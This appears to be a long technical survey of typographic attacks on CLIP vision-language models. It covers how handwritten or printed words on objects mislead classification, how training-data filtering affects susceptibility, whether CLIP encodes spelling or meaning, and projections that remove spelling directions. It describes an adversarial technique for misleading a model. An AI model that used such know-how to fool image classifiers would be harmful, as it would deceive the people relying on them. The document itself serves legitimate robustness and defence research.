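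The team concludes that synthetic notes are a good substitute for real ones. Models with a clean accuracy above 90% gave the same answer to the handwritten and digital versions of a photograph about 85% of the time. When the handwriting misled a model, the digital text also did so in 95% of cases. The reverse was less common. Digital text misled these models on 43% of the photographs, compared with 31% for handwriting, so it is a harder test and its results overstate how often a real note would mislead a model.

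How much they overstate it depends on the model. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, object accuracy was 27 points lower with print than with handwriting. The gap was 19 points for ViT-B/16, 14 for ViT-L/14 and 7 for the version of ViT-L/14 that takes pictures 336 pixels wide instead of 224. This is probably because an encoder with coarse patches cannot read some of the handwriting but reads clean print more easily.

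### Size, patches and resolution

In the survey, object accuracy had no clear relation to the number of parameters, but models with smaller patches were easier to mislead. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the ViT-B/32, which has 32-pixel patches, scored highest at 74.7%. The others, with patches of 14 or 16 pixels, scored between 61.9% and 70.9%.

Those models also differ in size, but the full results allow a cleaner comparison because they include both a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16 trained on each of six datasets. For five of the datasets, the ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, had lower object accuracy, by between 5 points (LAION-2B) and 21 points (OpenAI). With LAION-400M, the ViT-B/16 did about 5 points better. Smaller patches give the encoder more detail about each letter, so we would expect this pattern if legibility matters.

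Higher resolution also makes letters easier to read, but its effect on scores is inconsistent. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 81.4% with pictures 224 pixels wide and 85.7% with pictures 512 pixels wide, but OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% when the width rose to 336 pixels. Extra detail can help a model recognise both the object and the word, and which it helps more may depend on the training.

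Westerhoff and colleagues also report that misleading notes affect OpenAI's ViTs less than its ResNets, with average accuracies of 43.6% and 35.8%. Most of that difference is due to the ViT-B/32, which scored 60.8%. The other three ViTs average 37.9%, only slightly better than the ResNets. For all 99 models together, accuracy fell as the note took up more of the picture.

### One design, seven selections of data

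Comparisons between OpenAI, LAION and Google models mix many differences, but the survey includes a set of models that comes close to a controlled experiment. For DataComp, Gadre and colleagues trained the same ViT-B/16 on different selections from one pool of 1.28 billion web pairs. Every model saw 1.28 billion samples and used the same training settings. Westerhoff and colleagues later tested seven of these models on their photographs:

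| Basis for selecting pairs | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Object accuracy, handwritten | Object accuracy, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the caption | 317 million | 56.1% | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| Image content | 293 million | 57.2% | 98.5% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| Basic rules | 298 million | 51.6% | 98.6% | 90.1% | 83.0% |
| No selection | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
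| Image content and CLIP score | 140 million | 63.1% | 98.2% | 80.1% | 69.5% |
| LAION's rule (English, CLIP score above 0.28) | 130 million | 55.3% | 97.6% | 79.2% | 65.7% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 384 million | 57.8% | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

The filter in the top row, called "text" in the survey's model names, keeps English captions that contain a word from the class names of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. It doesn't look for writing in the picture. The image filter sorts pictures into 100,000 groups by their CLIP embeddings and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's photographs. This filter uses CLIP too, but doesn't compare pictures with their captions. The basic rules require an English caption of more than two words and a picture that is neither too small nor too elongated.

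The three models whose data passed a CLIP-score filter are the easiest to mislead. The older sets, RTA-100 and PAINT, show a similar split. On RTA-100, the four models without a CLIP-score filter scored 87.2% to 90.0%, and the three with one scored 71.5% to 76.6%. With 1,162 photographs, each SCAM figure has a margin of error of about two or three points, so the order of the top four rows means little, but the gap to the bottom row is far too large to be explained by which photographs were chosen. There is only one training run per filter, so variation between runs is unknown.

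Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's model passes on its susceptibility to models trained on the data it selects. That fits the loop described earlier, in which CLIP scores favour pictures that contain words from their captions. Gadre and colleagues show ten randomly drawn pairs from the CLIP-score selection, including a comic-book collection and *Football Manager 2016*, both captioned with their titles, but ten pairs are weak evidence. Nobody appears to have counted how often pictures in the seven selections repeat words from their captions. Since Gadre and colleagues released the pool and the filters, someone could do so with the text-spotting method from the LAION census.

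### Did the robust models simply learn less?

A model that has learned little from its data may also have learned little about reading. This could explain the result for the unfiltered pool, whose model reached only 45.9% on ImageNet, but not the results for the caption and image filters. The model trained on the image-content selection scored within one point of the CLIP-score model on ImageNet and had the same clean accuracy, but its object accuracy was 20 points higher. The model with the best ImageNet accuracy, 63.1%, was also harder to mislead than the CLIP-score model.

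Averaged over DataComp's 38 tests, however, the CLIP-score model scored 52.9% and the image-content model about 48%. Some of those tests require reading text, such as house numbers and film reviews rendered as images, so better reading may account for part of the lead. The CLIP-score model was slightly worse at matching pictures with captions. Overall, the robust models learned nearly as much about objects, but they may well have learned less about writing.

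The amount of training also matters. Misleading notes hardly affected the models trained at DataComp's two smallest scales, even when a CLIP-score filter had selected their data. The unfiltered model trained on 128 million samples scored 88.1% on photographs without writing and 89.8% on photographs with it. Park and colleagues' models began to read only at around 200 million samples, so the notes probably have little effect on these DataComp models because the models can't read them yet.

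More training makes models easier to mislead at larger scales too. With the filter that combines image content and CLIP score, object accuracy for a ViT-B/16 fell from 80.1% to 68.4% when the pool and the number of samples were both ten times larger. This complicates comparisons in the survey's table of ViT-B/16 models, which lists the seven DataComp models beside ones trained on LAION-2B and DataComp-1B. The LAION-2B and DataComp-1B models were trained on 34 billion and 13 billion samples respectively, so the datasets alone cannot explain their lower scores.

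To check whether the filter still matters after long training, one can compare DataComp's largest runs, which used a ViT-L/14 and 12.8 billion samples:

| Basis for selecting pairs | ImageNet | Object accuracy, handwritten | Object accuracy, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 72.3% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| LAION's rule | 75.5% | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 76.4% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

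The gap between no selection and selecting the top 30% by CLIP score is still 17 points. But LAION's rule, which also uses a CLIP score, didn't reduce performance with handwritten notes and reduced it by about 10 points with printed ones. So CLIP-score filters don't all have the same effect.

LAION's rule computed the score with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, while the top-30% filter used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which is much easier to mislead (40.1% against 60.8%). A scoring model that responds more strongly to writing might select more pairs because of the writing in their images. A difference in strictness is unlikely to be the reason, because a cut-off of 0.28 with ViT-B/32 also keeps about 30% of the pool before the restriction to English. Gadre and colleagues trained another ViT-B/16 on the top 30% by ViT-B/32 score, and it reached the same 57.8% on ImageNet as the one trained on the ViT-L/14 selection.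 Testing this other ViT-B/16 on SCAM would show whether the choice of scoring model makes the difference.

CLIP-score filtering cannot be the only cause of susceptibility. OpenAI and the MetaCLIP team instead selected their training pairs by searching captions for a list of queries, yet their ViT-B/16 models scored only 39.7% and 58.7%, respectively. MetaCLIP's model scored 19 points higher, so copying OpenAI's published method did not reproduce whatever makes OpenAI's models so easy to mislead.

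### Why a stronger reader can be harder to mislead

The survey seems to contradict the word-image test by Lin and colleagues, who concluded that the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B has a stronger bias towards text than OpenAI's. On SCAM, OpenAI's model is the easier one to mislead:

| Model | Score on word images | Object accuracy, handwritten | Object accuracy, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ViT-B/32 | 0.317 | 60.8% | 33.6% |
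| LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 | 0.368 | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| DataComp, unfiltered, 1.28 billion pairs, ViT-B/16 | 0.338 | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| DataComp, unfiltered, 128 million pairs, ViT-B/32 | 0.268 | 89.8% | 90.7% |

Handwriting is not the reason, since the order of the two ViT-B/32 models from OpenAI and LAION-2B is the same with printed notes. A more likely reason is that the tests measure different things. A word image contains no object, while a SCAM photograph pits the word against one. Let $I_0$ be a photograph with a blank note and $I_1$ the same photograph with the writing. The model chooses the word if

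$$m(I_0)<\Delta,\qquad \Delta=m(I_0)-m(I_1),$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the writing reduces the object's lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gives the object a lead of 0.04 and the writing reduces it by 0.05. The model then chooses the word. If another model starts with a lead of 0.09 and the writing reduces it by 0.07, it still chooses the object, although it responds more strongly to the writing. OpenCLIP's model may have a larger lead to begin with. The paired photographs in NoSCAM and SCAM would allow researchers to measure both quantities, but accuracy alone doesn't separate them.

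The word-image scores are also only roughly comparable between models, because typical similarities differ from model to model. Lin and colleagues took their words from LAION-2B's captions, which may favour the model trained on those captions.

Raw scores can be misleading. The smallest DataComp model in the table scored 0.268 on word images, which suggests fairly good reading, but neither handwritten nor printed notes lowered its accuracy. Much of that score may be the similarity this model gives to any word image and any typed word. Running Park and colleagues' ranking test on the survey's 99 models would avoid this problem and show whether models that read better really are easier to mislead.

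## Whether CLIP grasps what words mean or only matches their spelling

When a misleading word in an image is also one of the typed labels, matching letters is enough to change CLIP's answer. Some experiments avoid this problem by taking typed words out of the comparison, and others by replacing ordinary words with random letters, synonyms or look-alikes.

### Matching photographs with pictures of words

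For *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau made a word image for every class name, such as "playground", in ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. They ran the word images and the photographs through the image encoder of a ViT-B/32, without using the text encoder, then assigned each photograph to the class with the most similar word image.

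| What the photograph is compared with | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Word images | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Typed class names (ordinary zero-shot) | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Guessing | 0.27% | 0.1% |

Accuracy with word images is low, but it is about 57 times the guessing rate on Places365 and 106 times on ImageNet. (The paper's table swaps the two guessing rates.) A photograph of swings and slides looks nothing like the letters in "playground", so the encoder must place some written words near the things they name.

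Matching letters could still account for part of this, because some photographs contain their own class name, as a picture of a bakery may if it shows the shop's sign. Such photographs are probably too rare to explain the whole 10.6%, since many ImageNet photographs are of animals. Repeating the test on photographs without any detected text would settle the question.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) disputes some researchers' claim that distances between CLIP's image embeddings are unreliable because the contrastive loss never compares two pictures. It found that the supposed symptoms of this problem are about as common in DINO, which does learn by comparing pictures, and this makes the word-image test more trustworthy.

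### Reading strings that mean nothing

The same team then tested whether CLIP needs to know a word to read it. They made images of 20,000 real words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. The model had to match each image with the right typed string.

| Candidates | Right string for a picture | Right picture for a string |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 real words | 76.4% | 91.5% |
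| 20,000 nonsense strings | 61.8% | 79.2% |
| All 40,000 together | 60.7% | 76.0% |

Guessing would succeed 0.005% of the time in the first two rows. CLIP had almost certainly never seen most of these strings, so it cannot have memorised them as whole shapes. It must have learned something about letters, or groups of letters, that carries over to new combinations.

The first experiment suggests that a written word and the thing it names are close together in the embedding, so removing one might damage the other. The second suggests that most of CLIP's reading works without meaning, so it might be possible to remove the reading without that damage. Both findings can be true, because CLIP could read without relying on meaning and still add meaning when there is one.

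Familiarity could explain the 14.6-point gap between real words and nonsense just as well as meaning could. Real words contain common letter sequences, which appeared more often in the image encoder's training data. The text encoder also receives a common word as one or two familiar pieces but a random string as several unfamiliar ones, so some of the errors may come from the text encoder rather than the image encoder. But Lin and colleagues found slightly higher scores for rare words than for common ones in their word-image test, so familiarity doesn't always help.

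### A test from psychology

When people have to name a pictured object and ignore a word printed over it, the word slows them down. Psychologists call this picture-word interference. The delay is longer if the word is related to the picture, for example if the picture shows one animal and the word names another. A common explanation is that the picture and the word activate the same store of meanings, and similar meanings are harder to choose between.

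Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, adapted this test for CLIP. They printed 150 words in red across the centre of 274 pictures, one word at a time, which gave 41,100 combinations. Twelve of the words were broad categories such as "animal", and 138 were specific ones such as "dog". The model then had to classify each picture using either the broad or the specific words as labels. Since CLIP has no reaction time, the team measured how often the added word changed the model's answer:

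| Labels to choose from | Broad word on the picture | Specific word on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 92.8% | 28.3% |
| Specific | 41.2% | 74.0% |

In the 92.8% and 74.0% cells, the written word was itself one of the labels, and over 90% of the changed answers were that word. Matching letters is enough to explain this. In the other two cells, the written word was not an option, so the model could not simply pick the label with the same letters. When its answer changed, the new label fitted the written word, as "animal" fits "dog", in 36% of the changes to a broad label and 46% of the changes to a specific one. With twelve broad categories, a randomly chosen label would fit about 8% of the time. Because "dog" and "animal" have no letters in common, this is evidence that CLIP links written words to meaning.

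Many of the other changes probably come from red text being across the middle of the picture, whatever it says. The string "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18% of answers, and the invented words "atipol" and "alipil" changed 27% and 28%, compared with 58% for "animal".

Lemesle and colleagues then checked for the human pattern. They measured how closely each written word was related in meaning to the model's original answer, using Word2Vec, an older system that represents typed words as vectors. In all six image encoders they tried, related words were no more likely to change the answer than unrelated ones, and words spelled like the original answer had no special effect either. They concluded that CLIP's image encoder does not represent written words and pictures in a shared way.

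That conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because shared meaning could make a related word either more or less disruptive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog", 0.25 to "wolf" and 0.17 to "truck". If writing a word on the photograph only adds 0.07 to that word's own similarity, "wolf" rises to 0.32 and wins, while "truck" reaches only 0.24. Related words would then interfere more because they start closer to "dog", even though the written word's meaning has no effect. But if writing "wolf" also raises the photograph's similarity to related animals, it might add 0.05 to "dog", which would stay ahead at 0.33.

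There is some evidence for the first half of this argument, that a head start matters. Lemesle and colleagues found that answers changed more often when the model had been less confident beforehand. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) found that misleading words work better if they already have a high CLIP score with the picture. If related words usually have a head start and still don't interfere more, something may be cancelling it out, or Word2Vec may be too crude a guide to which words CLIP treats as similar.

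The team also compared embeddings directly. They calculated the similarity between every pair of 156 pictures, then added the same word to all of them and calculated it again. All the pictures became more alike, but "animal" had nearly the same effect as "person", and pictures with "animal" on them did not move noticeably closer to photographs of animals in particular. This tests sharing more directly, but it is not very sensitive. It would reveal a large shift, while the matching test in *Disentangling* only requires the right word image to be slightly closer than the others.

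### Colour words in the wrong ink

The Stroop test, from psychology, uses colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a version in which they had to choose between ten sentences of the form "The text is written in red color". When the word and the ink disagreed, CLIP picked the right ink for only 20% of the pictures. With sentences like "The text says red", it picked the right word for 97.8%. The gap was even wider for SigLIP 2, which scored about 5% for the ink and 100% for the word.

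CLIP could see the colour of the ink, since it named the colour every time when the team lowered the contrast until the letters disappeared into the background. The team also replaced the colour words with nonwords such as "GRIV" and "BLIR", keeping the font, size, position and ink the same. About 78% of CLIP's answers then matched only the ink, and another 10% matched both the ink and the colour word that the nonword resembled, because the two were the same colour.

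The nonwords that Teker and colleagues present as a way to remove meaning also remove the exact match in spelling. A picture of the word "red" and the typed sentence "The text is written in red color" contain the same three letters, so an encoder that only matched spelling would produce much the same results. Some of the remaining errors look like effects of spelling. For example, "GRIV" in red ink could lead the model to answer "green". A better test of meaning would use words like "banana" or "blood", which suggest a colour without naming it. Such words might have some effect, since Goh and colleagues reported a neuron for yellow that responds to the written word "banana".

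### Synonyms, look-alikes and depth

*Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) separates spelling from meaning with a dataset of two kinds of word pairs. Synonyms, like "couch" and "sofa", look different but mean the same thing, while paronyms, like "sofa" and "soda", look similar but differ in meaning. The encoder should place paronyms close together if it represents words by their appearance, and synonyms if it represents them by their meaning.

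They followed these pairs through the encoder's layers and estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how its vectors vary. In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and the encoder got better at telling words apart by meaning, but mostly because it got better at telling their spellings apart. Differences in meaning were clearly separate from differences in appearance only in the final block.

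This is plausible given how CLIP learns. The loss depends only on the finished embedding, so nothing directly rewards the early layers for representing what a word means. It is enough for them to identify the word, and the last layers can then add whatever helps to match captions. The result also fits Goh and colleagues' neurons for trash and piggy banks, which were close to the end of their network.

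Wang and Ma used this finding to build a defence against misleading text. They fine-tuned only the model's last layers to distinguish meaningful words from meaningless text patterns, and report that this made the model more robust. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because fine-tuning the last layers can change a model's answers for many reasons. One could test the explanation by fine-tuning earlier layers in the same way and seeing whether that helps less.

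### Meaning without a picture

Film reviews use words like "dull" and "moving", which, unlike "playground", don't name an object CLIP could have seen in photographs. In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues (2024) used such reviews to look for meaning that has no obvious visual counterpart. They rendered each review in twelve fonts, from plain type to handwriting. For each font, they trained a linear probe on the image embeddings to separate positive from negative reviews, then tested it on all twelve fonts.

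Most of the probes' F1 scores were between 0.6 and 0.78, where guessing gives about 0.5. The probes did nearly as well on most other fonts as on the font each was trained on, so they can't have relied on the letter shapes of one typeface. Vennam and colleagues interpret this as a subspace for the meaning of text, a set of directions in the embedding that depend on what the text says and not on how it looks.

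Because a probe learns from labelled reviews, it could learn that the letters "g-o-o-d" go with positive reviews even if the embedding recorded only spelling. To test for this, the team replaced every letter with the one nine places later in the alphabet, which turns "good" into "pxxm". Each word still had a consistent spelling, so a probe that relied on spelling should still have worked. The probe scored 0.58 to 0.61, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for ordinary text in the same font.

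That is good evidence that ordinary words have an advantage, but meaning may not explain all of it. CLIP reads random strings less accurately than real words, which would lower the score for "pxxm" anyway. The team also stresses that the probes trained on coded text failed on the other fonts, but this means little because the coded text appeared in only one font. The other fonts showed ordinary text, in which "good" was not replaced by "pxxm".

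Their second test needs no labels. They used each model's embeddings to calculate the similarity between every pair of 1,000 photo captions, then measured how closely the results matched those from Llama 3, a language model from Meta that served as the standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with Llama 3 was 0.23 for one CLIP model's text encoder and 0.26 for the other's. For the image encoders, which saw only pictures of the captions, it was between 0.13 and 0.27 depending on the font. With coded or jumbled text it was 0.07 or less. So CLIP's image encoder captures the relations between captions almost as well as its text encoder does, though neither matches Llama 3 very closely.

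A larger benchmark, *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It rendered pairs of sentences as images and compared the similarity of their embeddings with human ratings of the sentences' similarity. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 64.5 and the best CLIP-type encoder scored 72.0. Two encoders trained without captions, DINOv2 and MoCo v3, scored 13.0 and 14.3.

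Similar sentences often share words, though, so an encoder that only registered spelling would also score fairly well. Pairs of sentences in different languages would be a stricter test, since their spelling rarely matches. On the sets that include such pairs and other non-English text, the score of OpenAI's model fell to 35.1. The drop may be due partly to the lack of shared words and partly to CLIP's training on mostly English captions.

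### Where the results agree and clash

Nearly all of these studies suggest that CLIP reads in the second sense, by matching spelling, and the clearest evidence comes from the nonsense strings. They disagree about whether it reads in the third sense, by linking a written word to the thing it names. Lemesle and colleagues found no sign that pictures and written words share a representation. But *Disentangling* found that photographs match word images far more often than chance, and Vennam and colleagues found that CLIP grasps meaning even in film reviews.

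Part of the conflict disappears if we ask separately whether the embedding contains a word's meaning and whether it represents that meaning the same way it represents a photograph of the thing.

| Finding | Could spelling alone explain it? | Does it show overlap with photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling*: nonsense strings match their typed form | Yes | No |
| Teker and colleagues: the colour word beats the ink | Yes | No |
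| Lemesle and colleagues: "dog" changes the answer to "animal" | No | No |
| Wang and Ma: synonyms separate from look-alikes in the final block | No | No |
| Vennam and colleagues: sentiment probes work across fonts | Unlikely | No |
| *Disentangling*: photographs match word images | Only if they contain the word | Yes |

Lemesle's and Vennam's findings are compatible if CLIP stores much of its information about written words in directions that photographs hardly use. The only direct evidence that written words and photographs share directions comes from the matching test in *Disentangling* and a similar test in which Park and colleagues matched rendered captions to photographs.

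The shared space offers a way to picture this. Suppose the embedding of a typed word has two parts, $t=t_s+t_m$, where $t_s$ depends on its spelling and $t_m$ on its meaning. For a word image with embedding $w$ and a photograph with embedding $p$, leaving lengths aside,

$$w\cdot t=w\cdot t_s+w\cdot t_m,\qquad p\cdot t\approx p\cdot t_m.$$

A nonsense string has no meaning, so CLIP can match it only through $t_s$. If real words also matched only through $t_s$, photographs and word images would have nothing in common, and CLIP would match them no better than chance. CLIP does much better than chance, so $w\cdot t_m$ can't be zero for all words. It is probably smaller than $w\cdot t_s$, because CLIP picks the right typed word out of 20,000 76% of the time but the right word image out of 365 only 16% of the time, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

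### What this means for separating words from objects

If CLIP only matches spelling, the "teapot" sticker on the mug moves the picture's embedding along spelling directions, which photographs without text don't use. A linear projection could then remove those directions from every embedding, which would eliminate the pull towards "teapot" without changing accuracy on those photographs.

If the written word also moves the embedding towards those of real teapots, the same projection would remove only part of the effect. The rest lies in the directions that distinguish photographs of teapots from photographs of mugs, and deleting those would make the model worse at recognising both. It would then be better to intervene before the encoder turns the letters into a meaning. Most of the network comes before that point if Wang and Ma are right that meaning becomes distinct only in the final block.

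In either case, a projection can remove word meaning that photographs don't share, such as the sentiment of a review, without affecting object recognition. However, the model then loses that meaning for tasks that need it.

Teker and colleagues provide some evidence that written words are fairly easy to isolate. They averaged the embeddings of all their pictures of one colour word, in every ink colour, and did the same for another word. Subtracting the first average from a picture's embedding and adding the second made the picture more similar to the new word's sentence in every case. The same procedure for ink colours worked only 37% of the time, because the averages for different inks were weaker and pointed in nearly the same direction. But swapping one word for another is easier than removing all words, and these pictures contained no objects whose representation the change could have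 damaged.

One could measure the overlap directly by removing the spelling directions and repeating the matching test with photographs and word images. If matching accuracy fell to chance while ordinary zero-shot accuracy stayed about the same, little meaning would be shared. If photographs of playgrounds still matched the word "playground", a projection could not fully separate the two.

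## Separating spelling from seeing with a learned projection

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* looks for the spelling directions by training two linear projections of a ViT-B/32's 512-dimensional embeddings. "Learn to spell" is meant to keep what CLIP registers about written words and drop everything else, and "forget to spell" is meant to do the reverse. Spelling separates fairly well, but "forget to spell" also loses a good deal of CLIP's ability to recognise objects, so the results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the two abilities separate cleanly.

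### Five items and six pairs

Each training example has five parts. If the photograph shows a dog and the random word is "lantern", they are:

- the photograph of the dog
- its label, typed as "an image of a dog"
- a word image of "lantern"
- the typed word "lantern"
- the photograph of the dog with "lantern" printed on it

The photographs and labels came from ImageNet, and the words from a list of about 200,000. In half of the examples, a string of three to ten random letters replaced the word. The team kept about 20,000 words out of training for testing.

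The loss has six terms, each a contrastive loss like the one used to train CLIP, applied to a different pair of these items. Three pairs share the dog: the original photograph and its label, the photograph with the added word and that label, and the two photographs. The other three share "lantern": the word image and the typed word, the photograph with the added word and the word image, and the photograph with the added word and the typed word.

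Let $V$ be the sum of the three visual terms and $S$ the sum of the three written ones. Training then reduces

$$L_{\text{spell}}=S-V+\gamma R(W)\quad\text{or}\quad L_{\text{forget}}=V-S+\gamma R(W).$$

The signs are opposite, so "forget to spell" pulls the photograph with "lantern" on it towards "an image of a dog" and pushes it away from "lantern". Both encoders stay fixed, and training changes only $W$, a $k \times 512$ matrix that maps each image or text embedding $x$ to a shorter vector $Wx$.

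The last term is a penalty,

$$R(W)=\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert,\qquad \gamma=0.5,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It is zero when the rows of $W$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Such a matrix picks out $k$ directions and ignores the others, but it cannot stretch a direction to make it count for more. With $k=512$ there is nothing left to ignore, so $W$ only rotates the space and every similarity stays the same.

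### A mug in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The first is positive if the picture shows a mug and negative if it shows a teapot. The second is positive if the picture contains the letters "mug" and negative if it contains the letters "teapot". The typed label "mug" is at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and "teapot" is at $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. Both label embeddings have length 1, so the predicted label is the one with the larger dot product with the picture's embedding.

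The matrix $W=(1\;\;0)$ keeps the first number, drops the second and has a penalty of zero. It reduces the labels to 0.6 and −0.6.

| Picture | Embedding | Scores for mug, teapot | Answer | Scores after projection | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare mug | (1, 0) | 0.60, −0.60 | mug | 0.60, −0.60 | mug |
| Mug with "teapot" sticker, spelling only | (1, −1) | −0.20, 0.20 | teapot | 0.60, −0.60 | mug |
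| Mug with "teapot" sticker, spelling and meaning | (−0.2, −1) | −0.92, 0.92 | teapot | −0.12, 0.12 | teapot |

In the second row, the sticker changes only the spelling number, and the projection restores the right answer. In the third row, the word also makes the encoder represent the picture as more like a teapot. The projection removes most of the lead for "teapot", but not enough to change the answer.

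A "learn to spell" matrix would be $(0\;\;1)$. It matches both stickers to "teapot" and gives the two labels the same score for the bare mug. In the real space, nobody knows in advance which directions encode spelling, so training has to find them from the six pairs.

### Spelling fits into 64 dimensions

To choose $k$ for "learn to spell", the team used one term of the loss to train a matrix for every multiple of 32 dimensions up to 512. They then measured how often the model matched a picture of a nonsense string with its typed form. Accuracy was highest at 64 dimensions. The penalty largely prevents $W$ from stretching directions, so the improvement over the full embedding probably comes from discarding directions that are unrelated to the letters and add noise to the comparison.

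"Forget to spell" worked best with 256 dimensions. Of the six terms, the final version of "learn to spell" uses the three written ones and one visual one, while the final version of "forget to spell" uses the three visual ones and one written one. The table shows how often each version found the right partner. The versions chose among the 1,000 ImageNet labels in the first two rows and among about 20,000 candidates in the others. Where two figures appear, the first is for real words and the second is for nonsense strings.

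| Pair to match | Original CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and label | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Photograph with added word, and label | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Photograph with added word, and the original photograph | 90.0 / 89.5% | 1.2 / 1.0% | 97.8 / 98.4% |
| Word image and typed word | 76.3 / 61.9% | 91.9 / 88.2% | 1.4 / 0.1% |
| Photograph with added word, and word image | 98.9 / 95.6% | 99.6 / 99.1% | 9.1 / 2.0% |
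| Photograph with added word, and typed word | 62.6 / 48.5% | 90.3 / 84.8% | 0.2 / 0.05% |

An eighth of the dimensions is therefore enough to read text better than the whole embedding does, and those dimensions are almost useless for naming objects. Even with only the single written term, which does nothing to discourage object recognition, accuracy on photographs and labels fell to 1.0%, while reading accuracy was 89.6% on real words and 87.6% on nonsense strings. Adding the one visual term to the three written ones changed the reading scores by less than 0.1 points. With all six terms, those scores fell to 84.1% and 85.0%.

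The 64 dimensions still contain some trace of the scene. Low accuracy at naming objects doesn't rule this out, because a subspace for spelling may represent the typed label "an image of a dog" as little more than its letters, and most photographs of dogs contain no letters to match. The third row avoids this problem by comparing pictures with pictures. There, "learn to spell" retrieves the original photograph 1.2% of the time, more than 200 times the guessing rate.

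*Dyslexify* (2025) shows that written words are also easy to recover from other CLIP models. Its linear probes were trained on the class token in OpenCLIP models ranging from ViT-B to the very large ViT-bigG. At the last layer, they identified with over 99% accuracy which of 100 class names had been added to a picture. But a probe shows only that the information is there in linear form, not that it can be removed without harming anything else.

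### Real words and nonsense after the projection

CLIP scores 14 points higher on real words than on nonsense strings, but the gap shrinks to under 4 points in the 64 spelling dimensions. Whatever gives real words their advantage therefore seems to lie mostly outside these dimensions. This is only a rough check on whether the dimensions capture meaning, and the team did not present the figures that way.

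The "forget to spell" projection also matches real words with their typed form more often than it does nonsense strings. When trained with only the three visual terms, it matched 8.5% of real words and 0.5% of nonsense strings. Adding the written term lowered these rates to 1.4% and 0.09%, so real words were still matched about fifteen times as often.

This could be because written words share meaning with photographs, but the projection might also preserve familiar letter combinations better than random ones. The evidence is therefore indirect, but suggests that the projection separates spelling from seeing better than it separates written words from seeing.

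### What forgetting costs

The "forget to spell" projection raises object accuracy by 7.6 points on photographs with added words and lowers it by 6.3 points on photographs without them. In a mixed collection, the projection improves overall accuracy only when more than about 46% of the photographs have added words.

After the projection, adding a word to an image still lowers the model's accuracy by nearly 10 points, compared with nearly 24 for the original model. The added strings were random words or nonsense, and few of them can have been ImageNet classes. So this test mainly measures how much any writing disturbs recognition, unlike a test in which the written word is also one of the labels. Some of the remaining drop may come from letters covering the object.

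The 6-point drop could have two causes. Some of the discarded directions may serve both spelling and seeing, or removing half of the dimensions may lower accuracy whichever ones are removed. Leaving out the written term helped only a little, with accuracy of 51.5% on clean photographs and 41.4% on those with words. The team trained the two matrices separately, and nothing in the training loss makes one the complement of the other, so a useful control would be to delete the 64 spelling dimensions and keep the other 448. If clean accuracy then stayed near 56.7%, the drop would come from the small size of the "forget to spell" subspace and not from overlap.

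Both versions need the penalty. Without it, the accuracy of "forget to spell" fell to 12.9% on clean images and 9.4% on photographs with words. The accuracy of "learn to spell" on word images dropped by about 8 to 10 points. "Forget to spell" probably suffers much more because of the terms with a minus sign. A matrix that is free to stretch and squash can push pairs apart by distorting the whole space.

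### Drawing with each projection

The team also used the projections to generate pictures that show what each subspace contains. They did this with VQGAN, an image generator with no text input of its own. The program starts from a random code and adjusts it step by step until CLIP's embedding of the picture is as similar as possible to its embedding of a typed prompt. With ordinary CLIP, the prompt "peas" produces something like peas together with the letters of the word, since both raise the similarity.

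For the test, the team applied $W$ to both embeddings before comparing them. "Forget to spell" produced peas without the letters, while "learn to spell" produced little besides imperfect but legible letters. The team then generated 1,000 pictures from real words and 1,000 from nonsense strings and ran text-recognition software on them. The software detected text about 25 percentage points more often with "learn to spell" than with the original CLIP, and about 55 points more often than with "forget to spell".

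The count is lenient, because a detected word needed only to share two letters with the prompt and cover more than a tenth of the picture. A low count can also be misleading. Without the penalty, "forget to spell" had almost no detections, but only because every prompt produced the same red background. With the penalty, nonsense prompts still produced textures that looked like text, though they resembled Asian scripts more than the Latin alphabet. This would be expected if the projection removes the identity of the letters more thoroughly than the general look of writing.

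### From printed overlays to photographs

The "learn to spell" projections were trained only on digital text, so it was unclear how well they would work on real photographs. The first test used IIIT5K, a set of words cropped from photographs. With 1,000 candidate words, the 64-dimensional version scored 64.6% and the 128-dimensional version scored 67.7%, compared with 69.4% for the full embedding. With all 1,772 different words in the set as candidates, the 128-dimensional version scored 63.2% and the full embedding 63.0%. The large gains on clean word images did not carry over to photographed words, but the projections kept most of the full embedding's accuracy with a quarter of its dimensions or fewer.

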